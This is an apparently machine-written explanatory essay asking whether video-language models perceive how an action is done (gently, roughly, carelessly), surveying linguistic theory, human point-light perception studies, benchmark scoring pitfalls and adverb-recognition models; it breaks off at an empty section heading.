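# Do multimodal models perceive how an action is done, not just what is done?

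## What it means to see how an action is done

Manner is how someone carries out an action, including the speed, force, smoothness, and care with which they do it. It differs from the action itself (lifting, pouring, turning) and from the result, which is the change the action causes. People constantly notice manner and judge one another by it. Video-language models, which are AI systems that take video frames and text as input and answer in text, can name many actions and results. This doesn't show that they also perceive manner, which is harder to test.

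Carers turn patients in bed to change a diaper or prevent bedsores. The carer puts one hand on the patient's knee and the other on a shoulder, then rolls the patient onto one side. *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (Reuters, 2025) describes a 150-kg humanoid robot, AIREC, gently doing the same to a man in Tokyo. If a carer did it with a jerk, the patient would end up in the same position, and the caption "a carer turns a patient onto his side" would still be true. But *Types and indicators of abuse* (2015), guidance from Britain's Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), lists "rough handling" as a type of physical abuse, along with slapping and scalding. An observer who could name only the action and its result could not tell proper care from abuse here.

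### Manner and result in language

Linguists have studied this distinction for decades. In *Lexicalization patterns*, Talmy (1985) split a motion event into the thing that moves, the thing it moves relative to, the path, and the fact of motion, with a manner or cause attached. In "the pencil rolled off the table", "off" gives the path, while "rolled" gives both the motion and its manner. English verbs often combine the two, as in "slide", "bounce", "swing", "limp" and "stumble". According to Talmy, Spanish can express almost none of these examples the same way. Slobin, building on Talmy's work, concluded that languages differ considerably in how much emphasis they give to manner. This probably matters for any model that learns from captions, since people are more likely to mention what their language makes easy to express.

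*Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution* (Levin and Rappaport Hovav, 2008) sorts verbs by whether they specify how an action is done or what results from it. "Run", "pound" and "sweep" are manner verbs, and "clean", "fill" and "empty" are result verbs. The test is whether a speaker can deny a particular manner or result without contradiction. A speaker can say "I just wiped the table, but it's still dirty", so "wipe" does not imply that the table ends up clean. Someone can clean a dress by soaking it, by pouring bleach over it or, in the paper's example, by saying "abracadabra", so "clean" does not specify a method.

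Levin and Rappaport Hovav hypothesize that a verb's core meaning specifies a manner or a result, but never both. A manner verb has the form "x ACTS in manner M", and a result verb has the form "x ACTS, and this CAUSES y to BECOME S". In their account, the core meaning can fill only one slot, either M, which modifies the acting, or S, which names the final state. They tie this distinction to two kinds of change. A result is a change along a single ordered scale. For example, to warm something is to raise its temperature, and to ascend is to gain height. A manner usually involves many changes at once with no single scale. Waltzing is a repeating pattern of arm and leg movements, and no one quantity goes up or down as the waltz proceeds.

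Some linguists dispute the hypothesis that a single verb can't encode both manner and result. "Cut" seems to require both a sharp edge and a separation, although Levin and Rappaport Hovav reply that "she cut at the rope" describes only how the blade is handled. In *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning*, Beavers and Koontz-Garboden develop further tests and argue that some verbs do encode both. Both sides still treat manner and result as different pieces of meaning, and judging a model requires only that distinction.

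Two photographs, one taken before an action and one after, are often enough to establish its result, but they can't distinguish a waltz from a jog. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much movement adds to such before-and-after images, using 27,271 recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. Each recording was paired with a written instruction, and classifiers were trained to guess which of 17 verbs the instruction contained from the first and last frames, the arm's trajectory, or both. Adding the trajectory to the two frames supplied 0.059 bits of information about the verb (one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), while adding the frames to the trajectory supplied 0.282 bits. The trajectory's contribution was small, and about two-thirds of it came from two verbs, "move" and "put". It was negligible for "fold", because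 the last frame shows the folded cloth. The study did not cover adverbs such as "gently", where the end state would probably help much less.

When a verb names only a result, a speaker has to add the manner separately, typically with an adverb. *Adverbs and adverbials* (Maienborn and Schäfer, 2011), a handbook chapter, describes manner adverbs as specifying how an event unfolds. It also notes that these adverbs are usually optional and that dropping one leaves a true sentence, which makes testing models harder. For example, if Claire greeted the queen rudely, then Claire greeted the queen. A caption that doesn't mention that a movement was jerky is therefore still correct, and training on such captions doesn't correct a model for ignoring the jerkiness.

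Word order also affects whether an adverb describes manner. In "Claire greeted the queen rudely", the adverb describes how Claire gave the greeting. "Rudely, Claire greeted the queen" means that it was rude of her to greet the queen at all, even if she did it nicely.

### Five kinds of manner word

Manner words make very different demands on an observer, and a model could be good at one kind and hopeless at another.

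| Kind | Examples | What the observer has to pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and path | slowly, quickly, in a zigzag | Change of position over time |
| Force | gently, firmly | How hard one body pushes, pulls or grips another |
| Visible outcome | finely, coarsely | The state of the thing worked on |
| Emotion | angrily, sadly | A feeling, from face, posture and movement |
| Evaluative manner | carelessly, recklessly | Conduct measured against a standard |

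Whether an action counts as slow depends on what kind of action it is. In *The Logical Form of Action Sentences*, Davidson (1967) imagined a woman named Susan who crosses the English Channel in fifteen hours, which sounds slow until she adds that she swam. The same event is a slow crossing but a fast swim. To apply "slowly" correctly, a model needs to know the pace of the movement and have some idea of the usual pace for that kind of action.

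Observers have to infer force from a video because a camera does not record it. They judge it from how abruptly a limb accelerates, how far skin or a mattress gives way, and whether a patient's head lags behind the shoulders. If nothing moves, a gentle grip on a wrist may look identical to a painful one.

Outcome words have the opposite problem of being too easy. You can tell from the pieces whether someone chopped an onion finely. Maienborn and Schäfer note that manner and result can blend completely, so that if Arndt fixed the chair perfectly, the way he did it is hardly separable from the state of the chair. A model can therefore get such words right from one still image taken at the end, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it followed any movement.

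Emotion words describe the state of mind behind a movement. "Claire reluctantly went to school" is mainly about her attitude, and only secondarily, if at all, about how she walked. An angry person may slam a door or show no anger, and an actor may slam a door without being angry.

### Why "carelessly" is the hard case

Evaluative words add a further difficulty, illustrated by an English manslaughter trial of 1874 whose report J. L. Austin quotes in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Finney, an asylum attendant, had bathed a patient, Thomas Watkins, and asked him to get out so that he could run a clean bath. A new attendant at the next bath then asked Finney a question. Distracted, Finney reached down to turn on the water, turned the wrong tap and scalded Watkins to death.

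The judge told the jury that it would have been gross negligence if Finney had known Watkins was still in the bath and had turned on the hot tap instead of the cold, since he ought to have looked. But Finney said he thought Watkins had got out. If the jury thought this was mere inadvertence, it was an accident. They found him not guilty.

The attendant could turn the same tap at the same speed and with the same force, releasing the same water, whether he believed the bath was empty or knew it was not. The judge's verdict on his care would depend on what he believed. A model that perceived motion perfectly would describe both cases the same way, so it would have to get at least one wrong or decline to answer. Austin even doubts that turning the tap is the thing to assess. He suggests that the carelessness, if there was any, perhaps lay in thinking that Watkins had got out.

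What a person owes to others can vary in the same way, even when the movement is identical. Austin remarks that we may excuse treading on a snail by saying we did it inadvertently, but we can't excuse treading on a baby that way.

This argument doesn't cover every use of "carelessly". Austin also mentions its use for a visible style, such as the slapdash way someone slings plates into a cupboard. A model could learn to recognize that style from footage, but the style doesn't reliably show whether someone took care. A nurse may move in a brisk, offhand way after checking everything twice, or work slowly and tidily without having read the label.

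A recording can also contain more than movement. Film of the asylum bathroom might have shown whether Watkins was in plain view and whether Finney glanced at the bath, and a soundtrack would have caught the request to get out. Care sometimes shows in the method a person chooses. Gabrovska (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Manner Adverbials in German*, analyses the German words for "carefully" and "cautiously" through the agent's plan of action. On this analysis, acting cautiously means adding the goal of keeping risk low, which limits how the agent can do the task. So the argument rules out judging care from movement alone, but not from video with enough context, though the judge would also have to reason about knowledge and duty.

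Not every judgement of conduct depends on the agent's state of mind. *Recognising abuse in adults*, guidance from the London borough of Haringey, states that "intent is not the issue" and that what counts is harm, or the risk of it, to the person. Under that standard, rough handling is mostly a matter of force and its effects, which a camera might capture. Definitions in use tend to combine force with state of mind. Patient.info's *Safeguarding adults*, for example, refers to harm through "rough, careless or thoughtless behaviour", although "rough" calls for evidence about force, while "careless" and "thoughtless" call for evidence about what was in the agent's mind.

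### Three questions that a test can confuse

When a model fails to notice that a carer was rough, the explanation could lie in three quite different places.

The video may not show how the action is done. A blanket may hide the carer's hands, or the jerk may fall between two of the frames the model receives.

A model represents how an action is done if the numbers inside it differ consistently between, for example, gentle and rough handling. Researchers can check this by training a small classifier to tell the two apart using those numbers alone.

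A model may represent a difference in how an action is done but not report it or use it in its answer, because nothing in training linked that difference to a word such as "rough".

A wrong answer does not show which stage of a model failed, so *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) examines the stages separately on one simple task, recognising whether a clip runs forwards or backwards. It treats the handover from the visual part to the language part as a place where the order of events can get lost. Li and colleagues found a comparable loss in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Many of these models compress movement into a small set of discrete codes. The uncompressed trajectories held 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Every standard coding scheme tested kept less, and tighter compression generally lost more.

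Correct answers can also mislead, because a model that replies "gently" whenever it sees a nurse's uniform will often be right without perceiving how the action is done.

Robots and monitoring systems need the answer to all three questions to be yes. A robot told to turn a patient gently has to connect "gently" with particular speeds and forces, and then move that way. The Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025) reports that Shigeki Sugano, who leads the AIREC project at Waseda University, does not expect the robot to be ready for nursing care until around 2030. He says that safety becomes an issue "once humans enter the picture". A monitoring system in a care home is useless if the jerk is missing from its input, or if it registers the jerk internally but still logs "patient repositioned".

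### How a video-language model works

In the standard design, a visual encoder turns images into numbers, a connector translates those numbers for a language model, and the language model produces the answer. *PURA* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, notes that most video models take this design from single-image models and extend it to sequences of frames.

Software first picks still frames from the video, often about one per second. The encoder divides each frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. Common encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learned to do this by matching pictures with their captions. The connector, usually a small network, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, the word fragments it uses to process text. The language model receives a long sequence of visual tokens along with the question's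 tokens, and writes its answer one token at a time.

*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) uses a typical small model, with a SigLIP encoder, a two-layer connector and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its video training clips had 16 frames each, one for every five seconds of video. Each frame takes about 576 tokens (the total number of visual tokens divided by the number of frames), so even a clip this sparse takes over 9,000.

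Developers sample frames because visual features compete for room in the language model's input, a constraint described in *Aggregating Visual Information with Optimal Transport for VideoLM Token Compression* (2026). According to *HAS* (2026), the loss from skipped frames gets worse as videos get longer. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) states, "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

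Besides skipped frames, manner is also hard to perceive because an encoder built for single images processes each frame separately. It registers where the hand is but doesn't directly measure how fast it is moving, so later parts of the model have to work out the speed by comparing frames. Some newer designs help. The same survey describes encoders that process several frames together and capture local motion from the start, and Qwen3-VL, a model that *PURA* discusses, adds written timestamps, which at least give the language model timing information.

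### Reading the scores

A score means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. Chance is 50% on a question with two options and 25% on a question with four. Some tests give credit only if the model accepts a true caption and separately rejects a false one, so random yes-or-no answers would score 25%. A score of 55% on a two-way choice between "gently" and "roughly" is almost no evidence that a model can tell them apart, unless the test is very large.

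Plain accuracy also misleads when one class is rare. Suppose a care home films 1,000 turns, of which 20 are rough. A system that labels every turn "gentle" is right 98% of the time but misses every rough one. Balanced accuracy averages the score over the classes, so this system gets 100% on the gentle turns, 0% on the rough ones, and 50% overall, which is chance. A system that catches 15 of the 20 rough turns and correctly labels 882 of the 980 gentle ones is clearly better, yet its plain accuracy is lower, at 89.7%. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at 82.5%. But it would also raise 98 false alarms along with the 15 true ones. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this, so anyone who plans to act on the alarms needs the raw counts too.

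The human baseline is the score that people get on the same items. It shows whether the task is possible, provided the people and the model worked under comparable conditions. Viewers who watched the full video, for example, had information that a model given eight frames did not. The baseline also shows how far people agree, which may not be completely when they judge manner words. In *Adverbs Revisited*, Lee and Camboim de Sá (2025) trained two annotators with a background in linguistics to sort adverbs in sentences into classes such as manner, degree and speaker's comment. Over 229 examples, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Those annotators had written sentences and guidelines. People judging from a few seconds of film whether a carer was rough may well agree less, and where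 they do, a model's departure from the majority label is not necessarily a failure of perception.

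## What people and models see in movement alone

Someone deciding whether a carer is being rough can judge by the carer's face, the patient's wince and the noise of the bed, as well as the movement. To find out what the movement contributes, psychologists have to remove the other cues. Gunnar Johansson published the standard method in 1973. He marked a person's main joints with small bright spots, filmed the person moving so that only the spots were visible, and showed the film to observers. Ten or twelve spots gave a compelling impression of someone walking, running or dancing. Psychologists call such films point-light displays. When the film is stopped, observers usually no longer see a person. A Hanover College teaching page describes what readers see in two still frames as "a pattern of dots".

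People can see a person in a very brief film of moving dots. Johansson (1976), in *Spatio-temporal differentiation and integration in visual motion perception*, showed observers ten moving dots for between a tenth and half a second. Every observer saw someone walking or running when the dots appeared for a fifth of a second, and 40% did at a tenth of a second.

Telling whether the walker is a man or a woman takes much longer. *Temporal and spatial factors in gait perception that influence gender recognition* reports that viewers need more than 1.6 seconds, or roughly two step cycles, and that the film has to run at close to normal speed. Some aspects of manner probably also take longer to see than others. A glimpse may be enough to show that an arm is moving fast, but nobody can see an uneven rhythm in less than a step or two.

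### Seeing weight and force

In *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) tested whether people can infer force from movement. They filmed someone lifting and carrying a box, with only 21 bright patches visible, and asked 26 students and academics to judge how heavy the box was. They concluded that people can see the weight of a box by watching someone else lift and carry it.

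Runeson and Frykholm call their explanation "kinematic specification of dynamics". Kinematics covers positions, speeds and accelerations, and dynamics covers the masses and forces that determine them. Because bodies obey the laws of mechanics, forces affect how they move. They argue that human movement contains enough information for an observer to infer the forces that produced it.

Balance gives a simple illustration. Someone who holds a box out in front has to lean back to stay upright. If the person has mass M, the box has mass m and the box is a distance d in front of the feet, then the person's own centre of mass has to move back by a distance b, where M × b = m × d. A 70-kg person holding a 5-kg box 40 cm out needs to shift back about 3 cm. With a 25-kg box it is about 14 cm. The lifter can't leave this out without toppling forward. (The lean only gives the box's weight relative to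 the lifter's, so the observer also needs some idea of how big the lifter is.)

Lifting speed is a less reliable indicator of weight because a lifter can choose it. Geoffrey Bingham (1987) recounts that Runeson and Frykholm left speed off their list of informative properties because a lifter can make a box look heavier by raising it slowly. When lifters in a later experiment tried to deceive observers about the weight, the observers noticed the deception and judged the real weight fairly accurately.

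But observers do seem to rely on speed. In *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, 30 people identified weights from 5 to 25 kg by watching the lift alone. Heavier boxes changed the lifters' speed, hip angle and timing. When the experimenters manipulated these features for 15 more observers, speed affected the judgements most. This fits a rival theory that people use rules of thumb such as "slow means heavy" rather than working out the forces. People who used that rule would misjudge manner, because they would mistake a light box lifted gently for a heavy one.

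Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, found that people could also judge a box's weight well from photographs of someone carrying it or setting it down. They needed video only when judging from the lift itself. Some of what looks like sensitivity to movement may therefore be sensitivity to posture, which a model could pick up from a single frame.

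People can sometimes disguise their identity by changing how they walk. Michael Richardson studied walkers who tried to do this, and those who changed how they shifted their weight fooled observers more often than those who didn't.

I expect the claim about force to hold best when the body has to brace. A viewer can see someone brace to turn a heavy patient, but squeezing a wrist takes almost no bracing.

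### Emotion and gentleness

People can recognise emotion from the movement of a single arm. In 2001 Frank Pollick and colleagues recorded two actors knocking and drinking in ten different moods, including angry, sad and relaxed, and showed observers the arm as dots. The observers' confusions between moods fell along two dimensions, activation (from tired to excited) and pleasantness. Activation closely followed the physical movement of the arm. Observers could still perceive it when the researchers turned the dots upside down and scrambled their relative timing, which destroyed the impression of an arm, but they could no longer perceive pleasantness. So people can tell how energetic a movement is without recognising what is moving, but they need to see the joints in their proper relation to tell a happy knock from an angry one.

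Giuseppe Di Cesare and colleagues studied actions performed towards another person, which are closer to handling a patient. They used the psychiatrist Daniel Stern's term "vitality form" for the way someone performs such an action, such as gently or energetically. In a 2014 brain-imaging study, volunteers watched videos of the same actions done in both ways. They attended to what the actors were doing in one task and to how they were doing it in the other. Attending to how produced more activity in part of the insula, a region deep in the brain. This is decent evidence that people process the manner of an action partly separately from its goal. The study didn't measure how accurately people judge manner, and the videos showed whole actors, so movement wasn't the only cue.

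### Slow motion

Human judgements of manner also depend on how fast the recording plays. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people surveillance footage of a murder or a replay of violent contact in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, slow motion could make the act look more intentional. Viewers felt that the attacker had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. In one analysis, reported by Chicago Booth, the business school where Caruso worked, juries made up of slow-motion viewers would have voted unanimously for first-degree murder nearly four times as often as juries of normal-speed viewers. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

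In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018), 88 elite football referees judged 60 tackles, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Slow motion didn't significantly change how often they agreed with an expert panel (63%, against 61% at normal speed), but it made them harsher, multiplying the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5 in the statistical model. For a typical tackle that the panel thought deserved a yellow card, that raises the predicted chance of a red from about 6% to 13%.

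Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, asked 80 elite English officials directly whether the contact was deliberate. The officials said yes 54% of the time in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion made yellow-card incidents look milder and red-card incidents look worse.

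Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. Spitz and colleagues showed the same footage at normal speed and in slow motion. Mather and Breivik made every clip six seconds long, so their normal-speed clips included more of the build-up. Spitz's referees also chose a card and did not rate intent. Mather and Breivik point out that the American football result is based on one tackle, judged by people recruited online. The bias looks real for lay viewers of a few violent clips, but it is still unclear whether experts share it.

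This matters for tests of manner because human labels are usually the answer key, and annotators who watch slowed footage could introduce their bias into it. Playback speed also matters for a model's input. *Time and video speed perception* explains that an event's real duration is the clip's duration multiplied by the speed factor, so a 20-second clip at quarter speed shows five seconds of action. A model that receives frames without their timing has no direct way to calculate the real duration.

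### Point-light displays shown to models

*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six general models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on point-light clips. The test, ActPLD, has 228 clips made from motion-capture recordings, 158 of one person and 70 of people interacting. The models chose the action, or the intention behind it, from three options. They also described each clip freely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the description matched the true label.

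On the single-person clips, the models averaged between 34% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 40% (GPT-4o), while two human observers scored 93%. Chance on a three-way choice is 33%, and Kadambi and colleagues conclude that the models were only just above it.

Those averages are hard to interpret because half of each comes from the free descriptions, for which 33% isn't the chance level. The three-option scores range from 29% to 46%. Random guessing on 158 clips would score between about 26% and 40.5% 95% of the time, and nine of the twelve scores lie in that range or on its edge. On the interaction clips, five of the twelve scores are below 33%. Guessing could therefore have produced most of these scores, although Kadambi and colleagues describe all the models as above chance.

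The models mostly failed, but the input may be part of the reason. Each model received eight consecutive frames from the middle of a clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. If the answer was uninformative, the researchers tried an earlier or later stretch, up to three times. The methods section gives no frame rate. Eight frames last about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, and half that at 60. Johansson's observers could see a walker in a quarter of a second, so that may be long enough for walking. But ActPLD also includes washing windows, directing traffic and climbing a ladder, and a quarter of a second of window-washing may show only part of one wipe. Gemini had a further disadvantage because it received its eight frames tiled into a single picture.

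The human baseline comes from only two people, too few to show how much observers vary, and the methods section doesn't state whether they saw whole clips or the same eight frames.

Even a fair version of this test would mainly measure whether models can name actions. A few labels involve manner, such as "zombie march" and "stare down angrily", but ActPLD has no pairs in which the same action is done gently and roughly. A model could name every action correctly and still miss that a movement was violent. It might also detect the violence without finding the person in the dots, since Pollick's observers could judge how energetic a movement was even after scrambling had destroyed the body's shape.

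*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes an earlier failure in which a model, shown a slightly rotated still of a point-light figure, answered that it "appears to be a constellation". This is weak evidence about movement, since a still contains none and people often fail on such stills too. The more useful finding is that Gemini 2.0 failed to recognize simple point-light figures even with exaggerated limb positions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better, although small rotations could still make it fail. Scores like these can go out of date within one model generation. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of ActPLD with full video or newer models.

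*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can produce lifelike movement. The models write code that animates a point-light figure, and people judge the results. A model might do this well from written knowledge of anatomy and still be unable to recognise a walk on film.

### Hiding everything except motion

Point-light displays still contain some posture. *Time Blindness* (2025) removes even that by using videos of specks in which the content is visible only as a pattern over time. People identified 98% of the videos, while every video-language model tested scored 0%. The paper attributes this failure to the models processing each frame's spatial features before connecting the frames. But frame sampling could also produce this score. If a model receives frames a second apart, the specks in one may no longer correspond to those in the next, and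 then the pattern isn't in the input.

Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, ran a better-controlled comparison, although they tested trained video classifiers rather than models that answer in text. They took videos of five exercises, such as push-ups and jumping jacks, and transferred the motion onto random noise or scattered dots, so the movement remains but a single frame shows almost nothing. Twenty-two people practised only on ordinary videos, as the networks did in training, and then classified all three kinds of video. Chance accuracy was 20%.

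| | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 84% | 79% |
| MViTv2, a standard video network | 100% | 27% | 21% |
| Kumar and Giese's network, appearance pathway only | 96% | 25% | 20% |
| Kumar and Giese's network, motion pathway only | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Kumar and Giese's network, both pathways | 95% | 68% | 64% |

The motion pathway receives optical flow, a map of how fast and in which direction each part of the picture is moving. A filter reduces motion that doesn't match the motion around it, because parts of one body tend to move together. Without the filter, the full network's accuracy on moving dots fell from 64% to 33%.

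The appearance pathway received 16 frames spread over 80, about three seconds of video at ordinary frame rates, so too short a clip can't explain its collapse. Unfamiliarity might explain part of it, because random noise looks nothing like the network's training footage, whereas a flow map of a jumping jack looks similar in noise and in ordinary footage. MViTv2 may therefore make some use of movement in ordinary video. Its 100% score on ordinary video isn't evidence that it does, though, because posture and equipment make exercises like these easy to tell apart. Gentle and rough versions of one action offer far fewer such clues.

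## Models trained to recognise adverbs

Researchers need footage labelled with adverbs to train a network to tell a gentle action from a rough one. For a long time they had almost none, as the big action datasets recorded only what people were doing. In *Human Action Adverb Recognition*, Pang, Zha and Lu (2018) introduced ADHA, which they describe as the first benchmark for the problem. It has 12,000 clips, about three seconds long on average, of 32 actions such as hugging, smoking and climbing stairs. It uses 51 adverbs, but most suit only some actions, so each action has about 11, giving 350 pairs such as "smoking sadly".

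Many of the 51 words describe a mood or attitude, and people read moods differently. Three annotators labelled each clip, and a model's answer was scored against the annotator who came closest to it.

Even so, the scores were very low. The best model combined the picture, optical flow, body pose and facial expression, and its mean average precision was 9.7 out of 100. Average precision measures how well a model ranks all the clips for a given adverb. At each correct clip, you calculate the share of clips so far that were correct, then average those shares. A random ranking would score roughly 3.5, because a clip has on average 1.81 of the 51 adverbs.

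Using facial expressions helped the model recognise only some adverbs. In one version, it raised the average precision for "happily" from 6.6 to 7.9 but left "heavily" at 5.8. ADHA therefore partly tested whether models could recognise moods, and later work concentrated on adverbs that describe the action itself.

### Learning adverbs from narration

Doughty, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *Action Modifiers*, took their labels from the narration of instructional YouTube videos. When a presenter says "start by quickly rolling our lemons", grammar-parsing software extracts the verb "roll" and the adverb "quickly". The software skips past-tense verbs, since "finely chopped coriander" usually refers to chopping done off camera. The researchers searched videos of 83 tasks in cooking, DIY and car maintenance. They kept six common adverbs, in three pairs of opposites: quickly and slowly, finely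 and coarsely, partially and completely. This left 5,475 examples for training and 349 for testing.

These labels are noisy. A narrator may say "pour in the cream quickly" over a shot of cream that is already in the bowl. When the researchers checked the test clips, only 44% showed the action done as described within 20 seconds of video around the words. They removed the rest from the test set but left the training set unchanged.

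The method first has to find the action within those 20 seconds. A network computes a list of numbers for each second of video. An attention step compares each list with the verb, then averages the lists, giving more weight to the seconds where the action seems to be happening. So the method has to be given the verb, even at test time.

The network then places the clip and the phrase in the same space, where each is a point given by 300 numbers. The verb starts at a position taken from a standard word embedding, in which words with similar uses lie close together. Each adverb is a matrix W, a grid of learned numbers that moves the verb to a new position:

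position of "chop finely" = W(finely) × position of "chop"

Doughty and colleagues treat this transformation as invertible, so applying it backwards to a clip of fine chopping should lead back to plain "chop".

Here is an invented example with two numbers instead of 300. Suppose "chop" is at (2, 1). Before training, the matrices have no effect, so "chop finely" and "chop coarsely" are both at (2, 1) and the model can't distinguish them. Suppose that after training, W(finely) adds the first number to the second, and W(coarsely) subtracts the first number from the second. Then "chop finely" is at (2, 3) and "chop coarsely" is at (2, −1).

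Now a clip of someone chopping finely lands at (2, 1.2). It is 1.8 from "chop finely" and 2.2 from "chop coarsely", so the model correctly answers "finely". But training continues, because it minimises this quantity:

loss = max(0, distance to the right phrase − distance to the opposite phrase + 1)

The loss here is 1.8 − 2.2 + 1 = 0.6. It reaches zero only when the clip is closer to the right phrase than to the wrong one by at least 1, as it would be at (2, 1.5). A second loss of the same form replaces the verb instead of the adverb, for example comparing "chop finely" with "stir finely", to keep clips near the right action.

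A matrix can move different verbs by different amounts. If "grate" is at (1, 2), then W(finely) moves it to (1, 3), a shift of 1, whereas it moved "chop" by 2. This flexibility seems to improve accuracy at choosing between opposite adverbs, which was 80.8% with matrices but 74.9% when the researchers gave each adverb a single learned shift for all verbs. A more complicated transformation reached only 74.2%, which they attributed to overfitting.

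### Scoring against the opposite

The paper's main result is a mean average precision of 0.719 when the model ranks all six adverbs for a clip. When only one adverb is correct, average precision is 1 divided by its rank, so a correct adverb ranked second scores 0.5. The result therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the answers were right. A random order would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) ÷ 6, or 0.408.

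Ranking all six adverbs can also penalise the model for a correct answer, because the adverbs aren't mutually exclusive. A narrator who says "slice quickly" may also be slicing finely. Doughty and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model scored the labelled adverb above its antonym. Chance is 50%, a simple neural-network classifier got 68.5%, and their method got 80.8%. With 349 test clips, sampling error alone is about four points either way.

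Later papers adopted antonym scoring, which suits the labels but is a much easier task than noticing manner in ordinary footage. It gives the model the verb and the quality to consider, leaving only a choice between two opposite adverbs. A system monitoring a care home would have no such indication that force was relevant.

### Guessing the missing labels

Six adverbs cover only a few of the ways an action can be done. *How Do You Do It?* (Doughty and Snoek, 2022) found more adverbs in existing collections of captioned video. People wrote these captions after watching the clips, so the adverbs were much more reliable. In samples of 200 clips, between 89% and 93.5% of the labels were correct.

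This produced three datasets. VATEX Adverbs is the largest, with 14,617 ten-second clips, 135 actions and 34 adverbs in 17 opposing pairs. ActivityNet Adverbs has 3,099 clips and 20 adverbs, and MSR-VTT Adverbs has 1,824 clips and 18 adverbs.

Some adverbs are rare even in the largest dataset, so Doughty and Snoek also used clips that had a verb label but no adverb. A partly trained model guesses the adverbs for these clips and then trains on its own guesses, which machine-learning researchers call pseudo-labels. Its confidence in a guess depends on how much nearer the clip is to one phrase than to the opposite phrase:

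confidence = e^(−d₁) ÷ (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

For "finely", d₁ is the distance to "chop finely" and d₂ the distance to "chop coarsely". (The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, which would give the farther phrase the higher confidence.) The clip at (2, 1.2) in the example above has distances of 1.8 and 2.2, so the confidence is 0.599. The model would discard this guess because it falls just below the starting threshold of 0.6. Someone can chop finely, quickly and evenly at the same time, so the model may keep up to five guesses per clip.

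A fixed threshold would accept mostly common adverbs, because the model guesses them most confidently. The method therefore multiplies the threshold for each adverb by r^0.1, where r is the total confidence the model has placed in that adverb divided by the average number of guesses per adverb. The threshold is then 0.64 for an adverb with r = 2 and 0.52 for one with r = 0.25.

This method raised antonym accuracy from 60.3% to 63.9% when only 5% of the VATEX training clips had adverb labels. These figures are averaged over adverbs, so rare ones count equally. The gain was largest for the rarest adverbs, where accuracy rose from 50.9% to 58.2%. Accuracy was much higher, at 73.9%, when every training clip had a real label.

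Doughty and Snoek also tried a technique from action recognition that trains a network to give a clip the same label at normal speed and at double speed. Over five amounts of labelled data, it averaged 57.9%, compared with 59.5% for training on the labelled clips alone. They attribute the lower score to the network learning to ignore speed, which may help it name actions but removes the evidence for "quickly" and "slowly".

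### Predicting how much an adverb changes an action

In *Learning Action Changes by Measuring Verb-Adverb Textual Relationships*, Moltisanti, Keller and colleagues (2023) objected that many adverbs in the captioned datasets don't describe manner. The captions include people sitting outside and walking in, and sitting is arguably the same act indoors and outdoors. The researchers built a new dataset from cooking videos, Adverbs in Recipes, with 7,003 clips, 48 actions and 10 adverbs. At least three annotators checked each clip, and the researchers kept it only if most of them agreed that the action was visible and matched the adverb.

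They also changed what the network learns. Chopping an onion finely instead of coarsely makes an obvious visual difference, while chopping it slowly may make less. Nobody had measured these differences in the videos, so the researchers estimated them from text. A language model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the estimate δ for "chop finely" is:

δ = distance between "chop finely" and "chop coarsely" × similarity of "chop" and "finely"

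The similarity term was added because the distance alone was much the same for most verbs, even in combinations that make little sense, such as "run thinly". If the distance is 0.9 and the similarity is 0.6 (invented values), then δ is 0.54. The network is trained to output, from the clip, 0.54 for "finely", −0.54 for "coarsely" and 0 for the other eight adverbs. A variant that doesn't need antonyms compares "chop finely" with plain "chop".

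Using text distances seems to help. When the researchers set every δ to 1, one version of mean average precision on the recipe clips fell from 0.613 to 0.554. But δ depends only on the words, so every clip of fine chopping has the same target, however small the pieces are, and the network doesn't learn from it to measure degrees of fineness.

Hummel, Mercea and colleagues (2023), in *Video-adverb retrieval with compositional adverb-action embeddings*, returned to the shared space but started from the adverb and let the verb adjust it:

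phrase = a × gate × adverb + b × correction

The gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the verb and adverb, that scales each number in the adverb's position. The correction is another list computed from both words, and a and b are learned weights. For example, suppose "finely" is at (2, 4) and a and b are both 1. If the gate for "chop finely" is (0.5, 1) and the correction is (1, −1), then the phrase is at (1, 4) + (1, −1) = (2, 3). Training pulls the clip towards this point and away from phrases with the wrong verb or the opposite adverb.

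### A baseline that never sees the video

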